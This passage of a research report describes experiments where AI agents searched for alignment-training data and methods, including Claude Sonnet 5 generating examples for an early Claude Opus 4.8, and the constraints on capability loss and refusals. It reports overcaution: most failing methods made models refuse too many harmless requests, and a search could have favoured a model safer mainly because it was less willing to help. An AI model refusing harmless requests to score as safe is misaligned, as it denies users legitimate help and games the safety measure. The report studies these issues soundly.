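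A separate experiment on a far stronger model supports building safety into the data. The team gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and let it create training examples but not change the training method. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already learned from some alignment data, so the 2,400 examples don't account for the whole score.

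### Limits on what safety may cost

The agents had to preserve the model's general ability, and a method that failed this check was disqualified, however safe it had made the model. This report calls such a requirement a constraint. It was a loose one, because the tests were too small to detect modest losses. All ten winning methods passed even though they all reduced the model's ability to follow instructions, five of them by about 10 to 12 percentage points.

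In longer searches on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, the team scored ten safety problems together and added a limit on refusing harmless requests. On the smaller model, the best method that met every limit scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0 but failed because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Of the 73 methods that failed at least one check on that model, 69 exceeded the refusal limit. If the team had replaced this limit with a modest penalty for refusals, the search could have selected a model that was safer mainly because it was less willing to help.

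Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. *Safety Pretraining* and *Deep Ignorance* tested later training by fine-tuning on fixed text, so their results don't address that objection to the data-only proposal either.
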